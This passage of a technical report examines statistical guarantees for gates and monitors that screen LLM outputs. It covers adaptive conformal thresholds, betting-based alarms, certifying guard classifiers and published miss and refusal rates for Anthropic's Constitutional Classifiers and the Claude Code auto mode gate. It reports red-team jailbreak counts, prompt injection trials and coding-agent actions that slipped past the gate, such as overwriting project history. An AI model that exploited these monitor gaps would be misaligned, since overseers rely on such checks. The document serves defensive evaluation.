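Here α is the target, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger and so more likely to contain the correct answer.

The shop can apply the same idea to c, the doubt score below which it accepts replies. After each reply, c changes by γ(α − L), where L is 1 if the gate accepted a bad reply and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, an accepted bad reply lowers c by 0.019 and any other reply raises it by 0.001. The threshold holds steady when one reply in 20 is both bad and accepted.

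The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. Over T replies, the total change in c is γ times the sum of (α − L), so the average loss is

α + (c at the start − c at the end) ÷ γT.

The threshold c can't fall far below zero, because a gate with a negative threshold accepts nothing and makes no errors, so the threshold rises again. Capping c at 1 doesn't weaken the upper limit on errors. If c starts at 0.30, the average loss over T replies is at most 5% + 0.32/(0.02T), which is 6.6% after 1,000 replies and 5.2% after 10,000. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses the replies.

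*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A bad week can therefore follow a month in which the gate rejected nearly everything. The guarantee also limits the overall error rate, not the error rate among delivered replies. The shop must learn soon after sending a reply whether it was right, or the threshold will respond to old errors.

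Kotte reports that adaptive inference also missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, at each of the seven step sizes tested. But the printed update appears to have the wrong sign. Kotte's gate accepts *confidence* scores at or above a threshold λ, and the rule is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − L).

Under the printed rule, an accepted error lowers the threshold λ and lets more outputs through. The formula suits a doubt score, where a lower threshold is stricter, but a confidence score needs a minus sign in place of the plus. With the plus sign, a gate that accepts nothing keeps raising its threshold, and a gate that accepts everything from a poor model keeps lowering it. Consistent with this, the few runs that met the target withheld nearly everything.

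If the experiments used the printed rule, they don't test the method of Gibbs and Candès. That includes Kotte's better results under gradual change, where the share of settings that exceeded the target fell from 60% to 4%. A correct version might still have missed the targets in the 16 transfers, because those targets were for the delivered error rate.

### Monitors that bet on errors

A monitor raises an alarm when the gate's error rate has probably exceeded the limit, but it doesn't adjust the gate. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for daily use because false alarms accumulate. If a shop runs an independent test at the 5% level every day, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month.

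The betting method that Kotte used to certify thresholds solves this problem if the bet is reversed, so that errors make money. The shop starts with an imaginary £1. For each accepted reply that it checks, it multiplies its money by

1 + κ(L − α),

where L is 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one. It must choose the bet κ before it learns L, and κ has to lie between 0 and 1/α so that the money never becomes negative.

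Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next accepted reply is bad with probability q ≤ α. The expected multiplier is 1 + κ(q − α), which is at most 1, so the money can't grow on average. If the shop stops as soon as the money reaches £1/δ, its expected money is still at most £1. If the chance of ever reaching £1/δ were greater than δ, those cases alone would contribute more than δ × £1/δ = £1 to the expectation, which is impossible. The shop therefore raises the alarm at £1/δ, and the chance of a false alarm is at most δ however long the monitor runs. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

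With α = δ = 0.05 and κ = 2, a bad reply multiplies the money by 2.9, a good one multiplies it by 0.9, and the alarm sounds at £20. Three bad replies at the start are enough to trigger it, since 2.9³ = 24.4. The alarm takes roughly 43 checked replies if the true error rate is 15%, and about 260 if it is 10%.

With a fixed bet, 50 good replies in a row shrink the money to half a penny, and a rise in the error rate to 15% then takes about 118 checked replies to detect instead of 43. The shop can avoid most of this delay by setting κ from the error rate so far and betting nothing while that rate is below the limit. It can also check only some of the accepted replies, as long as it picks them at random.

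Monitoring raises an alarm only after customers have received the errors. Bista and colleagues point out that it can trigger a fallback or a recalibration but can't make the old guarantee valid again.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses betting to decide which outputs to release. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released outputs is at most α, plus the average drift the user has allowed for, plus a margin. This bound holds at all times simultaneously. The main part of the margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released outputs, so abstaining doesn't tighten it. The proof requires the data to drift no faster than a budget set in advance, and certificates expire at fixed times.

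### What labels on accepted outputs cannot guarantee

That assumption about drift can't simply be dropped. Many systems get correctness labels only for the outputs they accept. For example, nobody checks whether a refund would have been correct if the shop never offered it. Kotte proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, no gate with only these labels can guarantee that the error rate among its accepted outputs stays within α at every moment.

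A gate can keep its error guarantee against an adversary only by accepting practically nothing. The gate has to accept or reject each output before its correctness is known, so an adversary can wait for the first accepted output and make that one wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs is then one out of one, or 100%.

Kotte's proof does not depend on rejected outputs being unlabeled. The same adversary defeats a gate that receives the true label of every output, because that gate also receives each label only after deciding. Labeling rejected outputs as well therefore does not solve the problem, although Kotte concludes that it does.

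Kotte's own monitor with full labels never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers and accepted 65–97% of outputs on easier data. But the theorem behind it bounds the average risk of all past outputs above a given threshold, including those the gate withheld at the time. For example, if the gate withholds 500 good outputs before the monitor classifies the threshold as safe, and the next ten outputs are released and all wrong, the error rate is about 2% over all 510 outputs but 100% among those released.

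Full labels are still valuable. If a gate has closed during a bad period, labels on the rejected outputs show when conditions have improved. If only accepted outputs are labeled, the gate has to release some output before an improvement can be detected. A shop can get most of the benefit of full labels by having staff label a small random sample of rejected replies.

### Checking every point in a region

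All of these guarantees concern averages over replies, attackers or time. *Beyond Red-Teaming* instead looks for a worst-case guarantee that a guard classifier will catch every harmful prompt in a defined region.

No practical method can check every possible text, so the search takes place inside the classifier. A guard of this type turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The verification has three steps:

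1. Run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record their representations.
2. Draw a box around them, rotated to fit as tightly as possible. The box has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension.
3. For each dimension, take whichever limit contributes less to the total. With weights wᵢ and constant b, the lowest total in the box is Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If even this total is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, so an attacker cannot find a miss there. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the dimensions.

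The test covered three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and used boxes built from 10,000 harmful texts. Every configuration failed, whether it used a single box or several smaller ones around clusters. There was a hole even at the cautious threshold, which was set at the lowest score among 100 known harmful texts.

If those 100 texts resemble the rest, about 1% of the 10,000 score below the threshold, so the single box probably contains real texts that the classifier misses.

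A box can have a hole even when the classifier catches every known harmful text. Suppose a classifier adds two numbers and flags totals above −2.5. If the known harmful texts lie at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, −1), their lowest total is −2, so the classifier flags all three. But the tightest box around them, which here needs no rotation, includes the corner (−2, −1), which the classifier misses because its total is −3. With hundreds of dimensions, the worst corner combines extremes that may never occur together in any text. The method in *Beyond Red-Teaming* can't convert such a point back into a prompt, so finding a hole doesn't by itself produce an attack.

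The region, a single box, also contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back from its construction for the Llama classifier, so even a perfect certificate would not have covered the rest. A box large enough to include most harmful texts may also include harmless ones. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the held-back harmful texts, but its precision was only 56%.

A second version replaces the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same representations, and calculates how much of the mixture's probability lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balances the two error rates, the certified share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at the cautious threshold. These figures are also averages, and they apply to an attacker only if the attack prompts follow the fitted distribution.

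## Evidence from deployed systems

A fitted distribution is still a guess about what people will type. Companies that run live systems know what people type, but they publish more about refusals than about misses because misses, unlike refusals, usually leave no record.

### Refusals on production traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first prototype, designed above all for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is 19 conversations, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.23% to 0.59%.

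*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a shadow deployment of a successor on a month of production traffic from December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a classifier normally records its verdicts without acting on them. The successor flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with the older rate of 0.38%, but its own test of a previous-generation system on production traffic gave 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Two intermediate versions flagged even fewer queries: an "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with its prompt, and a cascade of two such classifiers. The final version's clearest improvement is that it needs only about a thirtieth of the previous generation's extra computation.

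The table also shows how often paid attackers found a serious vulnerability, meaning a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming independent attempts.

| System | Production queries flagged | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) |
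| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) |
| Final version | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) |

Cunningham and colleagues don't report labels for the flagged queries, so 0.05% is a flag rate rather than a false refusal rate. The false refusal rate can't be much above 0.05%, though, because wrongly flagged queries are a subset of all flagged queries and nearly all queries are harmless.

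The flag rate gives no information about misses, and the attackers' results give only a little. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts indicates how much effort attackers needed, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful answers that get through. If the final version were as easy to break as the previous generation, the results would still favor the final version at least this much about 15% of the time.

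### Miss rates for a gate on tool calls

Anthropic has published miss rates for another gate, the "auto mode" of its coding agent Claude Code. Before the agent runs a risky command, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorized the command. The first stage gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the command, a second stage reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports these results:

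| Gate | False refusals, 10,000 tool calls by employees | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic gives no intervals. About 9 misses in 52 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 30%, while 40 false refusals in 10,000 narrows that rate to between 0.3% and 0.5%. (The 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so these may be averages over repeated runs.)

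The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that looked harmless to everyone, and the gate may be worse at catching those. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history.

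In an outside stress test, Claude Code's auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones, according to a secondhand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers deliberately varied how specific the instructions were, and a Claude model did the labelling, with human checks. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without sending them to the classifier. Among the dangerous actions that did reach the classifier, the miss rate was 70%. Much of the gap between 17% and 81% is probably due to the choice of cases and the definition of "dangerous".

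Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the gate with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 143 testers refused it, while the gate blocked 937 of the same commands, giving the gate a miss rate of 11%. The experiment doesn't measure false refusals because every planted command was dangerous.

A second check by these testers would also have added little. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the gate blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Multiplying the testers' miss rate by the gate's gives an expected 9.5% of commands missed by both, but the actual figure was 10.4%.

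### Vendors' accuracy statements

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises a check that identifies correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy" and content filters that block up to 88% of harmful text and images. It gives no test set, sample size, labeller or confidence interval for either figure. Both figures are maximums, so a filter that blocked only 40% of harmful content would still be consistent with the claim.

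AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) attributes this accuracy to a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which it illustrates with mortgage approvals. The service converts the lender's policy document into logical rules about variables such as credit score and down payment. It then translates each question and answer into the same variables and uses logic to classify the answer as valid, invalid, or "satisfiable", meaning it could be true or false depending on something unstated.

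The logical step is exact, like a schema check, but the translation can introduce errors, and customers set a confidence threshold for it. If the translation turns a down payment of 20% into one of $20, the logical step will correctly evaluate the wrong claim. The rules can be wrong too. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. An accuracy figure from one policy may therefore not apply to another.

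AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" in the same sentence as a 99% figure. These claims conflict, because a proof that covered the whole check would leave no 1% error. It is also unclear which rate the 99% describes. If it means that the check passes 99% of correct answers, the false refusal rate is 1%, but there is no limit on how many incorrect answers also pass.

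The 99% figure may still be correct. Amer and colleagues proved that some rules have no perfect guardrail, but their proof sets no minimum for the average error rate, so that rate could be very low. A buyer can check the figure only by running a test.

### Failures that operators have described

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes failures of an output check in ChatGPT. Classifiers are supposed to block responses that go against the model's safety training, including in conversations with people in distress. They sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds, but did not report how often the classifiers failed. It also found that the model's safety training can become less reliable in very long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive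 conversations* (2026) describes later updates for risks that emerge gradually. An audit that samples single messages could easily miss such failures, so a chatbot audit should sample whole conversations.

The software around a classifier can fail even when the classifier is right. During the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output classifier flagged harmful text that one attacker had elicited, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so the attacker appeared to have bypassed every safeguard. An audit of the classifier's verdicts alone would have missed this error, so audits should use the text that users received.

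### Auditing a gate

The refund shop can use its own data instead of published figures to evaluate its gate. Suppose the gate accepted 93,300 replies last quarter and rejected 6,700, and the shop saved all of them. The shop chooses its sample sizes in advance, draws 3,000 accepted and 300 rejected replies at random, and has reviewers label them without knowing which ones the gate accepted.

The reviewers find 6 bad replies among the 3,000 accepted ones, so the estimated delivered error rate is 0.2%. The standard way to put limits on such a rate is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also use. For k bad outputs among n, the upper limit is the error rate p at which k or fewer bad outputs would occur only 2.5% of the time:

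Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to k.

The lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Because the limits are calculated from exact binomial sums, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time at any sample size. Here the interval runs from 0.07% to 0.44%.

Among the 300 rejected replies, 81 are bad (27%, interval 22% to 32%). Scaling both samples up gives about 187 bad replies accepted and 1,809 rejected, for a miss rate of 187/1,996, or 9.4%. Combining the ends of the two intervals gives a range of 3% to 22% for the miss rate, with at least 90% confidence. The false refusal rate, estimated from the same labels, is between 4.6% and 5.3%. The miss rate is much less certain because the accepted sample contains only six bad replies.

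If the reviewers find no bad replies at all, the upper limit has a simple form. The chance of no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. No errors in 3,000 sampled outputs gives a 95% upper limit of 0.10%. (The two-sided interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is 0.12%.)

The rule of three assumes independent outputs. Anthropic reports that an outside company tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against models running in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But if each scenario either always succeeds or always fails, there are only 72 observations, and the limit for similar scenarios is 4%. The result is also weak evidence that the gate works, because attacks on the latest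 Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing no successes.

### Samples that mislead

Complaints are a poor substitute for random samples, because few customers will report a refund they weren't owed. Complaints also lack a denominator, so a rise may only mean that the shop has more customers.

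A sample of accepted replies alone can't show how much the gate reduces errors. An error rate of 0.2% among delivered replies could come from a gate that stops 90% of bad replies, or from an LLM that rarely makes mistakes and has no gate.

Sampling only flagged cases can reverse a comparison. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages don't show which mode is safer unless we also know how often each mode's sessions are flagged. For example, if the pipeline flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about 6 harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and about 7 in auto mode.

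Microsoft says its service for detecting unsupported claims accepts other languages but is optimized for English, so a shop that uses it to check Welsh replies should audit those separately. Each audit covers only the period it sampled, so a shop that wants to be alerted to problems as they arise also needs continuous monitoring.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Labelling 3,300 replies by hand takes a long time, so many teams use a judge model instead. In Microsoft's safety evaluations, for example, a GPT-4o model labels the test data. Feng and colleagues' formula converts a true error rate into the rate a judge would report. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation in reverse to recover the true rate.

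Suppose the judge passes 95% of good outputs and fails 90% of bad ones. If a share θ of outputs is good, the judge passes 0.95θ of all outputs correctly and 0.10(1 − θ) by mistake. If it passes 90% overall, then

0.95θ + 0.10(1 − θ) = 0.90, so θ = (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 94.1%.

The true share of bad outputs is therefore about 6%, although the judge marked 10% as bad. This judge overestimates the share of bad outputs when more than two thirds of outputs are good and underestimates it when fewer are.

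Uncertainty about the judge's two accuracy rates can greatly widen the interval. If the shop knew them exactly, 10,000 judged outputs would give 94.1% ± 0.7 percentage points. If it estimated them from 200 good and 200 bad examples, the formula by Lee and colleagues gives ± 3.4 points. Judging a million outputs would hardly help, because about 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the judge passes good outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mix of labels after a small pilot. With 350 good and 50 bad examples, the margin falls to 2.7 points.

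In this example, the shop would do better without the judge. If people labelled 400 random outputs instead, the margin of error would be 2.3 points. Collecting 200 bad examples at random would also require reading about 3,400 outputs. The judge is worthwhile if the shop can reuse the same accuracy rates for many audits. The correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad outputs both stay the same.

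The correction is almost useless when errors are rare. If 0.2% of accepted replies are bad, this judge marks 5.2% of accepted replies as bad, nearly all by mistake. With 200 good examples, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points, or about 18 times the true error rate. Such a judge is better used to choose which replies people read.

### Bounding very rare harms

Suppose a shop has accepted a million LLM replies and wants to know how many reveal another customer's address. A classifier marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. People read a random 1,000 of those and find 20 leaks, which shows with 95% confidence that the 10,000 contain at least about 130 leaks. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole million might easily have contained none.

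This directed sampling doesn't give an equally good upper limit. If people also read 2,000 of the other 990,000 replies and find no leaks, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of nearly 1,500 leaks among those 990,000. To lower that limit, they have to read more of the replies that look harmless.

Nazeri and colleagues apply directed search to a narrower problem, the probability that an LLM gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far gives a lower limit on the total. For example, if the search finds a harmful answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 1 in 10,000.

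To decide which branch to explore next, the method compares the LLM's internal state with the average difference between its states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It also favors more probable branches. Poor guidance makes the search find less, but the lower limit still holds if the checker is right, because the method counts only answers it has found and checked. In three of the four experiments, the checker only looked for words from a short list, so it could also flag harmless answers.

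The tests used small open models and a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for roughly 11 to 95 complete answers. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so its 95% interval for the probability of harmful output started at zero and had an upper limit between 4% and 28%, depending on the setting. The directed search gave a proven lower limit above zero in 38 of 40 settings, and the highest was about 1.3 in a million.

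Another approach, *importance sampling*, draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the LLM and reweights them. If the real LLM has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a certain harmful answer and the unsafe version has a one-in-a-thousand chance, each time the unsafe version gives it counts as a millionth of an occurrence. The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the real one can. But a single run may give an estimate that is far too low if it misses a few heavily weighted answers. Nazeri and colleagues classify the existing work of this kind on LLMs as producing estimates without guarantees.

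A lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer can disprove a safety claim but can't support one. For example, if a supplier claims that a given prompt produces at most one harmful answer in ten million, a proven lower limit of one in a million disproves that claim.
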